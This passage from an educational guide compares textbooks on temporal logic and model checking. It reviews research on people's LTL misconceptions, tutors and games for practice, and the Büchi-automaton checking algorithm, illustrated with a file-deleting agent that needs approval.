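Answers to exercises are harder to find. Baier and Katoen's book has about 90 pages of exercises but no solutions. Sample solutions from Aachen's exercise classes are on a course site for enrolled students. Huth and Ryan offer solutions to the starred exercises, but only to instructors. The review of the second edition counts this among the book's few weaknesses and says it hinders self-study. However, a publisher's description on OpenCourser's *Logic in Computer Science* page promises students model solutions to some of the exercises.

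Two free resources partly fill the gap. Huth and Ryan's website has a multiple-choice tutor, which had slightly over 50 questions when Van Raamsdonk reviewed it, all with answers and many with explanations. The Technical University of Munich's *Exercise Sheets* include public solutions for LTL, LTL equivalences and CTL. These match the first two levels of competence, reading and writing formulas, where uncorrected mistakes do the most harm.

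### What the 2008 book lacks

Baier and Katoen's book doesn't teach the use of any tool. Section 2.2.5 presents nanoPromela, a simplified version of the input language of the model checker SPIN, to explain the semantics of such languages. A reader can finish the book able to explain how a model checker works without having run one, and so without reaching the third level of competence.

The book also has no chapter on methods that search using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. Many hardware and software checkers now use these methods. Neither Baier and Katoen nor Huth and Ryan has a section on LTLf, the finite-trace logic that checkers of tool-using agents rely on. The closest material is in sections 4.1 and 4.2 of Baier and Katoen, which cover finite automata and safety properties. A reader who knows those sections will find LTLf easy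 to learn, except for how X behaves at the last position.

Chapter 10 has a subtler problem, which is how far the computed probabilities can be trusted. The standard method for MDPs, value iteration, keeps a value for every state, improves the values step by step, and stops when they seem to have converged (*Optimistic Value Iteration*, 2019).

For example, suppose that at each step a pending request has a 1 in 2,000 chance of approval and a 1 in 2,000 chance of final refusal, and otherwise stays pending. Approval and refusal are equally likely, so the true probability of eventual approval is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and its estimate after n steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ). If the program stops when one step changes the estimate by less than 0.0001, it stops after about 1,600 steps and reports 0.40, with no warning to the user. Slow processes like this are common in safety work, where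 the events of interest are rare.

Interval iteration, a method proposed after the book appeared, avoids the error. It adds a second estimate that starts at 1 and moves down, and it stops only when the two estimates are close together. In the example, the upper estimate is still about 0.60 after 1,600 steps, so the program continues.

But interval iteration requires preparing the model first, for a reason that also explains one of the corrections to chapter 10. Suppose an agent can either do nothing and stay where it is, or ask once, with a 0.5 probability of approval. The highest probability of approval, x, must satisfy x = max(x, 0.5). Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves this equation, and the correct answer is the smallest, 0.5. Theorem 10.100, on page 851, gives equations of this kind for reachability probabilities, and the errata add the condition that the solution must be the minimal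 one. Interval iteration fails on this model because an upper estimate that starts at 1 stays at 1. The usual remedy is to transform the MDP first so that only one solution remains. *Optimistic Value Iteration* proposes a different one: run the ordinary method first, guess an upper bound from its result, check the guess, and try again if it fails. This may take many attempts in difficult cases.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) strengthens the guarantees with a proof of the method in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so a computer has checked the correctness argument. After chapter 10, the best next step is Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues' *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026). They report that most entrants in tool competitions still rely on variants of value iteration, so this weakness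 in the stopping rule is worth understanding before trusting a tool's output.

### How the two books treat fairness

A fairness assumption rules out runs that are possible in the model but unreasonable, such as one in which a person never answers the agent's request. The two books treat fairness very differently.

Baier and Katoen introduce fairness in 15 pages of chapter 3, before any temporal logic. They define three strengths of fairness for a set of actions. One example of an action is "approve", which is possible in the file-deleting agent exactly when the agent is waiting.

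- Unconditional fairness: approvals happen infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: if approval is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often. In LTL this is G F r → G F a.
- Weak fairness: if approval is possible at every moment from some point on, it happens infinitely often. In LTL this is F G r → G F a.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters for the faulty agent, which can also go straight from waiting to deleting. Weak fairness excludes the run in which the agent waits forever, but not the run that cycles through idle, waiting and deleting, because the request does not stay pending in that run. Strong fairness excludes both, since approval is possible infinitely often in the cycle but never happens.

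So under weak fairness the faulty agent fails the requirement that every request is eventually approved, but under strong fairness it passes. An unauthorised deletion can still occur in a strongly fair run, but a later request is approved, which is enough to satisfy G(r → F a). A careless choice of fairness assumption can therefore hide the fault when checking this formula. According to Section 3.5.3, a fairness assumption cannot change the verdict on a safety property as long as every finite run can continue in a fair way, so the faulty agent fails the deletion rule ¬d W a under either assumption. The errata are useful here too, because several correct the chapter's remarks on weak and strong fairness.

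Baier and Katoen return to fairness three more times, for LTL (pages 257–269), CTL (358–372) and MDPs (883–893). Huth and Ryan have only one section with fairness in its title, on pages 230 and 231. They attach a list of conditions to a CTL check and let "on all futures" and "on some future" refer only to runs in which each condition is true infinitely often. With the single condition ¬r, the sound agent satisfies AG(r → AF a), so every request is approved on all fair futures. The reader learns in ten minutes how to make a tool accept a reasonable assumption. Weak fairness fits this pattern, because F G r → G F a is equivalent to ¬r ∨ a being true infinitely often. Strong fairness doesn't fit, since it requires infinitely many approvals only if there are infinitely many opportunities. A learner who stops at these two pages can state a fairness assumption but lacks the vocabulary to ask whether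 it is too strong.

Huth and Ryan explain the until operators better. They introduce U and W together, as equals, and say afterwards which operators could be left out. They also warn that the English word "until" is misleading. Someone who says "I smoked until I was 22" means that they stopped, whereas p U q puts no restriction on p once q has happened. Baier and Katoen build LTL from X and U and define the other operators from them. Their section on weak until comes only on page 252, after the section on how to specify properties. Beginners who start writing rules before that page are likely to write the deletion rule with U instead of W.

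### When another book is better

*Systems and Software Verification* (2001), by Bérard, Bidoit and colleagues, may be the most suitable book for practice in writing specifications. Its first part explains the theory simply, and its second covers writing temporal logic specifications in practice. Huth and Ryan's treatment of LTL gives that subject about one page, and Baier and Katoen's gives it eight. The book's third part surveys the model checkers of the time and is badly out of date.

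*Model Checking* by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (second edition, 2018) is the better choice for someone who wants to verify software or hardware. The publisher's description, reproduced by the SAU Tech Bookstore, lists topics that did not exist when the first edition came out in 1999, including SAT-based checking, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement and the checking of software. The simplest SAT-based method gives a solver a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly if some run of at most k steps breaks the specification. For the faulty file-deleting agent, k = 2 is enough to find the run idle, waiting, deleting. Abstraction refinement starts from a deliberately coarse model. If the model checker returns a counterexample that the real system cannot produce, the program uses it to make the model finer and tries again.

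Chapter 18 of the same book covers infinite families of finite-state systems, the problem from the fourth level of competence, where any number of file-deleting agents share one person who approves requests. The chapter proves that for one family of systems, no algorithm can settle the question for all sizes. The book has no chapter on probabilistic models, so it cannot replace Baier and Katoen for someone who wants to work with MDPs.

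*Temporal Logics in Computer Science* (Demri and colleagues, 2016) is for graduate teaching and self-study, with exercises in nearly every chapter and a section on studying it alone. It covers what each logic can express, how hard it is to check, and how to decide whether a formula can be true at all, which are fourth-level questions. Chapter 9 is especially relevant to research on AI agents. It covers alternating-time temporal logics, in which a formula can express that a group of agents has a strategy to bring something about whatever the others do. If a person must approve any deletion first, the agent has no strategy to delete anything by itself, but the agent and the person together do. CTL cannot draw this distinction, because EF d means only that a deletion is possible, not who can bring it about. The book covers neither tools nor probabilities.

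A textbook can also be too theoretical for a beginner. RWTH Aachen lists Klaus Schneider's *Verification of Reactive Systems* (2004) as additional reading. In a review, Ouaknine admires the book but names its three target audiences as "theoreticians, theoreticians, and theoreticians" and warns practitioners against it.

Michael Fisher's *An Introduction to Practical Formal Methods Using Temporal Logic* (2011) suits a reader who finds Huth and Ryan too brief on LTL but does not want to study automata first. It covers one logic, a form of LTL, and shows how to use it to specify a system, prove properties by deduction, check a model, and execute the specification as a program. Its examples include software agents and robots.

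The *Handbook of Model Checking* (2018) is a reference work of more than a thousand pages, but two of its chapters are also useful to learners. Chapter 3, by Seshia, Sharygina and Tripakis, explains how to build a model, which most textbooks treat only through examples. Chapter 28, *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*, by Baier and others, covers the foundations for finite MDPs and probabilistic temporal logic in fewer than 40 pages, compared with 164 in chapter 10 of *Principles of Model Checking*. It is a good second account for someone who already knows CTL and has little time, but it has much less room for examples.

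Several newer books also cover temporal logic. Javier Esparza and Michael Blondin's *Automata Theory* (2023) takes an algorithmic approach, from finite automata to Büchi automata and LTL. It suits readers who want to understand or build the automata behind run-time monitors. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, is closest to the concerns of AI safety. It presents temporal logic as one way to state requirements for an autonomous system, but most of the book is about finding failures and estimating how likely they are. Its readers need probability and some programming more than logic. Tim Nelson's online book *Logic for Systems* teaches modelling through Forge, a teaching tool descended from Alloy, the modelling language in Huth and Ryan's second chapter. Learners write small models from the start and reach temporal operators later. The second edition of Schreiner's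 *Thinking Programs* (December 2025) covers programming languages, data types and programs as well as continuously running systems, so it is a broad course in logical modelling and a slow way to learn temporal logic.

### Which pages serve which level

Lecturers differ on which book to recommend. The University of Cambridge's *Reading List* for its course on temporal logic and model checking puts Huth and Ryan first, with the note "Buy this if you buy anything". It does not mention Baier and Katoen, though it is recent enough to include an article from 2009. RWTH Aachen teaches from Baier and Katoen and gives Huth and Ryan as additional reading, but Katoen is one of the lecturers. The Cambridge advice is therefore more impartial, though it was written for a particular course and includes no opinion of the longer book.

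Most people who work on AI agents will do best reading both books, in the order the table lists. The table gives the pages to read for each level of competence, and readers can skip the rows for levels they have already reached.

| Level | Huth and Ryan | Baier and Katoen | Other books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading formulas | 172–183, 207–215 | 94–125, 229–238, 313–328 | Fisher |
| Writing formulas | 183–187, 215–221, exercises 245–254 | 126–140, 239–269, 334–340, exercises 300–312 | Bérard and colleagues, part 2 |
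| Modelling and checking | 187–207, 221–238 | 19–88, 151–228, 270–297; with probabilities 747–795 and 832–868 | *Handbook of Model Checking*, chapters 3 and 28 |
| Extending the methods | 358–413 | 449–672, 796–815, 869–893 | *Model Checking*, chapters 13 and 18; Demri and colleagues, parts III and IV |

Huth and Ryan's pages are enough for the first two levels, except that their book has no counterpart to Baier and Katoen's account of safety, liveness and fairness on pages 107 to 140. A person who writes rules for agents needs that account to tell which rules a monitor can enforce by blocking a call. At the third level, Huth and Ryan's pages are enough to find out whether a bad run exists in a small model, but a learner who wants to know how probable it is needs Baier and Katoen's chapter 10.

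## Why do trained people still get formulas wrong, and what practice helps?

Textbooks define each LTL operator in a line or two, but someone who can repeat the definition may still be unable to use the operator. Since 2020, researchers at Brown University and their collaborators have tested students and specialists on short formulas, and in every group at least a fifth of the formulas people wrote were wrong. Many of the errors came from misconceptions about what an operator means. These are harder to catch than careless mistakes, because someone who rereads the formula with the same misconception will think it is correct.

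### How the studies worked

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues write in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) that a talk on robot planning prompted their work. Two of them attended the talk, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

One study of LTL misconceptions ran four rounds of questions over two years. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course used Quizius, a program in which students write and answer questions, and which favours questions that students answer differently. This helped to uncover difficulties that experts no longer notice, and four of the final questions came from students. In 2021, 57 students from the next year's course answered 19 questions in a median of 93 minutes, and 29 researchers who already knew LTL answered nine each. In 2022, 11 more students explained their reasoning aloud while answering, which made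 it easier to tell misconceptions from slips.

The questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, or a locomotive with three similar on-off features. In some, people had to translate a formula into English. In others, they had to translate English into LTL or decide whether a given trace satisfies a formula.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), added LTLf and collected over 3,000 more answers from five groups. Two were successive classes on self-programming agents at a UK university, and a third came from a symposium on finite-trace logics for AI. The other two were the same US embedded systems class, which answered first after only reading a textbook and again after a lecture on LTL.

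| Group | People | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| US logic students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| UK students, 2023 (LTL and LTLf) | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| UK students, 2024 (LTL and LTLf) | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium, 2023 (LTL and LTLf) | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| US embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 31 | 66% | 48% |
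| The same class, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. Judging a single trace was easier still. In the 2024 study, the UK students got 2% to 3% of those questions wrong and the symposium group got 8% wrong. So someone who judges traces almost perfectly may still write one formula in four incorrectly.

The symposium group did worse than the UK students, but the students were better prepared. They had attended lectures on LTL and LTLf and had worked through the 2022 questions as homework, while the specialists had 15 minutes at a conference and no introduction to LTLf. The comparison therefore does not show that expertise is useless. The small change in the embedded-systems class does not show that its lecture failed either, because the second set of questions was harder.

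The percentages are rough in other ways. The researchers' 28% error rate is based on only 58 formulas, about 16 of them wrong. Both US courses gave credit for taking part, even if the answers were wrong, so some students may not have tried hard. The same instructor taught all three US logic classes.

Ambiguous English raised some of the figures. For example, "Blue will turn on" was meant to say that the blue light is on now or later, but it can also mean that the light changes from off to on. In 2021, 18 of the students' answers were right for an unintended reading of this kind. Without those answers, the students' 47% would fall to about 41%. Greenman and colleagues then reworded the questions, and only one of the researchers' answers had this problem.

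### Forgetting that a formula starts at position 0

The most common error in writing LTL was leaving out G. In one item, the formula must require that whenever red is on, blue is on at the same moment or later. The answer is G(red → F blue), and the typical mistake is red → F blue. Greenman and colleagues call this error implicit G, because the writer assumes that the formula applies at every position even without G.

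The trace ∅ {red} ∅ ∅ … shows the mistake. The red light comes on at position 1 and blue never follows, so the requirement fails. But the formula red → F blue is true, because red is evaluated only at position 0, where it is off.

The same mistake would make the liveness rule for the file-deleting agent useless. That agent always starts in idle, where *r* is false, so r → F a is true of every run, and a model checker would report that the property holds even if a request could wait forever.

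People also overlook a missing G when reading formulas. Given red → X X X red, people described a light that comes on again three steps after *every* time it is on. Four of the researchers' answers had this error. When people wrote formulas, every question in every round had at least one answer with a missing G.

### Until, in three versions

One reading item separates two misconceptions about U. It asks for the meaning of (red U blue) ∧ G red. Three people with three ideas of U would give three different answers:

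| Idea of "red U blue" | Resulting meaning of the whole formula |
|---|---|
| Correct: blue comes on at some point, and red is on until then | Red is always on, and blue comes on at some point |
| Weak until: blue may never come on | Red is always on |
| Exclusive until: red must go off when blue comes on | Impossible, because red would have to be both on and off |

The formula red U blue is false on the trace {red} {red} {red} … because blue never comes on, but a person who reads U as W (weak until) says that it is true. The formula is true on the trace {red} {red, blue} {red} …, but a person with the exclusive reading says that it is false because red stays on when blue comes on.

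Half of the 2021 students, nine of the 11 students in 2022 and two of the researchers showed the weak-until misconception, the belief that x U y can hold even if y never occurs. Someone can have this misconception and still write a correct formula. For example, (x U y) ∧ F y is correct, but F y is superfluous because U already requires y to occur, so a person who adds it probably has the misconception.

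The everyday meaning of "until", which Huth and Ryan warn about, explains much of the exclusive reading. *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk on this research by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, compares two sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" leaves open whether the robot then goes. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" implies that the motor then stops. The second sentence needs the formula on U (¬on ∧ dest), because on U dest also accepts the trace {on} {on, dest} {on} …, in which the robot reaches its destination and keeps driving.

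The until operator, U, is tricky even for people who study it. A common wrong answer in the 2022 study was (G red) U ¬red, which Greenman and colleagues call unsatisfiable, but it is true of any trace on which red is off at position 0. U allows the awaited event to happen immediately, and then nothing has to be true beforehand. If red is on at position 0, the formula is false, because G red would have to hold there and red could then never go off.

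Keywords can mislead as much as symbols. In 2021 the students used Electrum, an extension of the modelling language Alloy that writes X as `after`. Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", using "after" to join two events as in English. Electrum treated the space between the terms as an implicit "and", so it accepted the formula but with a different meaning. The 2022 course replaced the keyword with `next_state`, and Alloy's board agreed to change the language so that spaces no longer mean "and".

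### The right condition at the wrong position

Another item asks people to express in LTL that red is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Four students in 2021 gave answers such as (¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red). They seem to have read it as a sequence in which red is off, then comes on, then stays off. But ∧ does not move time forward, so both halves start at position 0, and nothing makes them refer to the same red state.

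On the trace ∅ {red} {red} {red} …, red comes on and never goes off, yet the formula is true. Its first half is true because red comes on at position 1. Its second half is an implication, which is true at position 0 because red is off there. The correct formula, ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), puts the last condition inside the until.

A shorter wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which describes the *last* time that red is on. It accepts {red} ∅ {red} ∅ …, which has two red states. The 2024 study collected 24 answers of this kind from 14 people, including some from the symposium group. Greenman and colleagues call the error "implicit prefix" because the writer has specified nothing about what comes before. An agent that pays refunds could follow this rule and still refund a customer twice.

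Beginners also misjudge which states X refers to. For "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", 11 answers in the 2024 study were like G ¬X X X red. Each X moves one step ahead, so X X X red refers only to the state three steps later. The formula therefore allows red in the first three states and forbids it afterwards. The trace {red} {red} {red} ∅ ∅ … breaks the rule but satisfies the formula. A correct version is G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red).

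### Errors that appear when traces end

People also made errors with LTLf, most of them about how long a trace must be. In one item, they had to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). In LTL, this means that once the red light is on, it blinks forever. On a finite trace, each red state requires another red state two steps later, so the light can never be on. Seven answers missed this, and one added that the trace must have at least three states.

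The opposite error is to write a formula that accepts traces it should reject. One item describes a blue light that starts on, is off in the second state and keeps alternating after that. Nine answers used weak next, a version of X that is also true when there is no next state. Their formulas accepted a trace with only one state, in which the light is on, though the description requires at least two states.

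Another item was to write a formula for "Green is on in the final state." In LTLf, F G green expresses this. No LTL formula can, because an infinite trace has no final state, but six answers gave F G green for LTL too. People who write rules for tool-using agents are likely to run into these errors often, because they will learn LTL from a textbook and then use LTLf.

### Can people check a specification by reading it?

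Approving a specification is harder than the tasks in these studies, because the reviewer must decide whether *every* behaviour the specification allows is acceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities in which each operator has a time window. For example, F[0,30] goal means that the robot reaches its goal within the first 30 steps.

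Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. They each looked at 30 cases from a grid version of capture the flag. Each case had a map and a specification for the blue team's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, whether some such plan loses, or whether no plan can satisfy it.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid": they usually recognised valid specifications but mostly missed those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake.

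Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between raw formulas, indented English and decision trees, though they preferred the English. So unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims, and found that none had tested this on people other than the papers' own authors.

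In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to work through examples first. They asked 55 people to decide whether a specification guarantees a win in a similar game, this time with two possible answers. A control group simply answered. Before answering, the others had to draw three winning plans that fit the specification if they thought it valid, or one losing plan if they thought it invalid. Some of them also had software that rejected any plan that broke the specification.

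| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. But the study had only one session and 16 to 18 people per group, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

The study design may explain part of the result. Suppose a specification requires the robot to reach the goal within 30 steps and to keep away from opponents for the first ten: F[0,30] goal ∧ G[0,10] safe. It is easy to draw three winning plans that satisfy this specification and conclude that it is valid. It is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose, for example if an opponent catches the robot at step 15. Consistent with this, in the group without feedback, wrong answers about invalid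 specifications were more likely to come with plans that satisfied the specification.

One participant found a better approach, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to find such cases may help, though they did not test this.

People do better on easier tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used a structured interface to describe an agent's behaviour with LTLf queries. They could match a query to one of four descriptions and the reverse, though some ignored the constraints on what happens along the way. Matching a description to a query is much easier than ruling out every bad behaviour, so this result does not contradict the other two studies. It suggests that a good interface can bring beginners to the first level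 of competence, reading formulas.

### How the LTL Tutor makes its questions

The Brown group used its catalogue of misconceptions to build the LTL Tutor, a free website for people who already know the basics of logic. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Teachers can run their own copy using the code in Brown PLT's *LTL Tutor* repository.

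The tutor has two kinds of question. In one, the learner reads an English sentence and picks the matching formula from a list. In the other, the learner decides whether a trace satisfies a formula, or which of several traces does.

To create a question, the tutor generates a random formula with at most four atomic propositions. It then makes wrong answers by altering the formula with rules that each correspond to a misconception. For example, if a sentence requires that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on at that moment or later, the correct formula is G(e → F h). The table shows three alterations of this formula, each with a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas.

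| Wrong answer | Misconception | Trace | Correct formula | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e → F h | Implicit G | ∅ {e} ∅ ∅ … | false | true |
| G(e → h) | Implicit F | {e} {h} ∅ ∅ … | true | false |
| F(e → h) | Swapped G and F | ∅ {e} ∅ ∅ … | false | true |

With the tutor's alterations, a learner's wrong answer is evidence of a particular misconception. Changing symbols at random would be simpler, but it could produce answers such as G(e ∧ F h). Few learners would choose that formula, because nothing in the English sentence suggests "and", and we would learn little from the choice about what they had misunderstood.

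After a mistake, the tutor shows a trace on which the learner's answer and the correct one differ. The learner can also step through a trace and see which parts of the formula are true at each position.

The tutor keeps a score for each misconception. Every mistake adds to the scores of the misconceptions behind it, and recent mistakes count for more. The scores affect the next set of questions, so a learner who often forgets G gets more formulas containing G. After five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the learner's most likely misconception. The explanation, which educational researchers call a refutation text, states the wrong idea, then the reason it is wrong and an example. Prasad and colleagues chose this format because it has worked in many other subjects.

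One gap in the tutor is its published rule for weak until, which changes α U β into the equivalent formula (α U β) ∧ F β and so cannot produce a wrong answer. Another rule may still lead the tutor to show a revealing trace, but the tutor would then attribute the error to a different misconception. Learners should test themselves on weak until separately, using the trace {red} {red} {red} … and the formula red U blue.

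The tutor's English can also be poor. It has fixed translations for common patterns and otherwise translates one operator at a time, so F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". A wrong answer to such a question may reflect confusion about the English more than about LTL. Prasad and colleagues chose not to use a language model for the translations because a mistranslation would teach learners something false.

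The tutor has no exercises in writing a formula from scratch, and it covers only infinite traces, so someone who will write rules for agent sessions needs to practice LTLf elsewhere. The questions from the 2024 study are public. They begin with finite traces that break a formula, and the learner has to explain why each one does.

### Do people who use the tutor improve?

By April 2025, about 254 people had used the tutor. They had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 (23%) wrong. The most common misconceptions were implicit G (29% of wrong answers) and reading a formula as stronger than it is (24%). The 23% error rate cannot be compared with the 47% of wrong formulas in the 2021 class, because picking a formula from a list is easier than writing one.

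The users answered an average of about nine questions each and got about two wrong. At that error rate it takes about 21 questions to make five mistakes, so many users probably left before the tutor explained any misconception. A learner who wants this feedback will probably need to answer at least 20 or 30 questions.

The 2025 paper does not measure whether users improve. Prasad and colleagues addressed that question in their March 2026 talk, using a statistical model that estimates how a student's chance of answering correctly changes with the number of questions they have answered. The model accounts for each student's baseline and each formula's difficulty. This is better than comparing early answers with late ones, which could hide real progress because the tutor deliberately gives people more of what they find hard.

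The slides plot the chance of a correct answer against the number of questions answered, but give no figure for the gain. Even a clear upward trend would leave doubts about whether the tutor helps, because the analysis has no comparison group that practised in another way, and learners who struggle may give up early. People may also get better at the tutor's style of question without getting better at writing formulas.

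The best support for the LTL Tutor's method comes from a tutor that uses the same idea to teach how programs behave. Lu and Krishnamurthi tested it in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions* (2024) and concluded that it "appears to improve understanding" in several settings. This makes it plausible that the LTL Tutor works, though nobody has shown it directly.

### A game for complete beginners

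*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser game for people who have never seen a formula. The player is a wizard who may switch up to two of four runes on or off each turn, which adds a position to a finite trace. To cast a spell, the player has to find a trace that makes the spell's formula true while keeping the enemies' formulas false.

The game begins with propositional logic and adds operators one by one, teaching those about the past before those about the future. One past operator, "once" (written O), means that something is true now or was true earlier. With it, the deletion rule becomes G(d → O a), which means that whenever the agent deletes, an approval has already come. This is equivalent to ¬d W a but closer to ordinary English, so some people may find it easier to get right.

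Bisping and colleagues designed the game as an introduction to logic, to be played for 30 to 60 minutes or more, and they have not measured what players learn. None of the cards uses until, so the game does not help with weak or exclusive until. A learner who has already read Huth and Ryan's section on LTL can skip the game.

### Testing one's own formulas

Learners need the most practice in writing formulas because that task has the highest error rate, but none of these tools provides it. Greenman and colleagues suggest asking learners for traces that satisfy a formula and traces that narrowly fail to. This fits the lesson from the capture-the-flag studies about looking for behaviour that satisfies the formula but violates what the writer intended.

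One can write a few short traces before writing the formula, decide which should pass, and then check each against the formula by hand. Suppose an agent must pay a refund exactly once per session, and let *f* mean that it pays a refund. Formula A is F(f ∧ X G ¬f), the wrong answer that 14 people gave in the 2024 study. Formula B is ¬f U (f ∧ X G ¬f), which is correct in LTL. Formula C is ¬f U (f ∧ ¬X F f), where ¬X F f means that no refund comes later.

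| Session | Should it pass? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ | no | no | no | no |
| ∅ {f} ∅ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {f} ∅ {f} ∅ | no | yes | no | no |
| ∅ {f} | yes | no | no | yes |

The third session shows that A allows a double payment. The fourth shows that A and B both wrongly reject a session that ends with its only refund, because X requires a next position. All three formulas give the same results on the first two sessions, which are probably the ones most people would think of.

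Nobody has tested whether this exercise improves people's formulas, but it takes only a few minutes and relies on judging single traces, the task at which trained people made the fewest mistakes. A learner with a misconception may still judge the traces wrongly, so it is worth having software check the answers.

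## How do Spot and the non-probabilistic model checkers help a learner test a formula?

Software can check a formula independently of its writer's misconceptions. Spot, a free set of tools for LTL, can find a trace on which two formulas differ. Model checkers such as NuSMV and SPIN can find a run of a model that violates a formula. One algorithm can do both jobs, and it is short enough to work through on paper for a small example.

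### The algorithm, worked on the deletion rule

An LTL formula has to be true of every run of a model, and there are usually infinitely many runs, so nobody can test them one by one. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen turn the problem round and look for a single run that breaks the formula:

1. Negate the formula.
2. Turn the negation into a Büchi automaton, which then accepts exactly the traces that break the original formula.
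3. Run the automaton alongside the model.
4. Search for a joint run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Any such run is a counterexample, and if there is none, the formula holds.

The rule that the file-deleting agent deletes nothing before approval is ¬d W a. A trace breaks it if the agent deletes at some position and no approval has come by then. In LTL this is (¬a) U (d ∧ ¬a). An automaton with two states accepts exactly these traces:

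| State | Label it reads | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| watching (initial) | neither a nor d | watching |
| watching | d without a | broken |
| watching | a | none |
| broken (accepting) | anything | broken |

If an approval arrives first, the automaton has no next step. Only infinite runs count, so it correctly rejects the trace, since the trace satisfies the rule. The three-state automaton for run-time checkers had a separate state, *cleared*, for this case. The Aachen slides define the combination only for automata that always have a next step, so one would add that state back for a proof.

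To combine the automaton with the agent, we pair their states. Each time the agent enters a state, the automaton reads that state's label. The faulty agent, which can go straight from waiting to deleting, gives this joint run:

| Agent enters | Label | Automaton goes to |
|---|---|---|
| idle | ∅ | watching |
| waiting | {r} | watching |
| deleting | {d} | broken |
| idle | ∅ | broken |
| waiting | {r} | broken |
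| deleting | {d} | broken |

Repeating the last three rows forever gives a run that is always in the accepting state. The counterexample repeats idle, waiting, deleting forever, and its first three states already break the rule. The sound agent reaches only the pairs (idle, watching) and (waiting, watching), because its next new state is approved, where the automaton stops. No run of this agent reaches the accepting state, so the rule holds for it.

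The requirement that every request is eventually approved, G(r → F a), shows why the search is over infinite runs. Its negation, F(r ∧ G ¬a), says that at some point a request is pending and no approval ever follows. The automaton for the negation starts in a state that accepts any label. Whenever r is true and a is false, it may either stay there or move to an accepting state, where it can remain only while a is false. One trace can therefore have many runs through the automaton, and the trace violates the requirement if any of them is accepting. The sound agent can wait forever, so the search finds a loop in which the agent keeps waiting and the automaton stays in its accepting state. It returns the run idle, waiting, waiting and so on.

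The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must return to one of them, so the program only needs to find a reachable accepting state that lies on a cycle. This is why tools print a counterexample as a beginning followed by a loop. If the learner adds an assumption, such as ¬F G r for "no request stays pending forever", the same algorithm checks ¬F G r → G(r → F a).

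The method negates the formula because checking that an automaton for the formula itself accepts every run would require an automaton for the opposite property. Negating a formula adds one symbol, but the opposite of a Büchi automaton with n states may need about 2 to the power n log n states, as Kupferman explains in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*. If an automaton on finite traces never has a choice of steps, swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives its opposite, but this fails on infinite traces. There, the swap turns an automaton that accepts "infinitely many a's" into one that accepts "infinitely many b's", and the trace a, b, a, b, … satisfies both.

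### Why the automaton can become very large

The automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, because its states have to record everything about the past that still matters. For example, suppose a rule requires an agent's steps 11 to 20 to repeat the pattern of deletions in steps 1 to 10. In LTL, with d meaning that the agent deletes something at that step, this is ten conditions joined by "and": d now exactly if d ten steps later, d at the next step exactly if d ten steps after that, and so on. After ten steps the automaton's states must show which of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns occurred, so it needs at least 1,024 states. For a pattern of 20 steps it needs more than a million, although the formula is only a few times longer.

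The number of atomic propositions also matters. With n of them there are 2ⁿ possible labels, a source of exponential growth in several parts of the translation, according to Spot's release notes (2025). When a formula has more than four propositions, Spot first looks for parts without temporal operators that it can replace with a single new proposition. For example, "the user is logged in and the amount is small and the account is open" counts as one proposition if its parts occur nowhere else in the formula. A learner can do the same by hand, which also makes the formula easier to read.

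Rules for agents are usually short, and the automaton for each of the file-deleting agent's two requirements has only two states. Combining one with the model at most doubles the number of states, so in practice the size of the model is a bigger problem than the size of the formula.

### Comparing versions of the same rule

Spot uses the same algorithm to compare formulas, with one formula taking the place of the model. To test whether formula f implies formula g, it builds automata for f and ¬g and looks for a trace that both accept. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* describes equivalence as two such tests, one in each direction.

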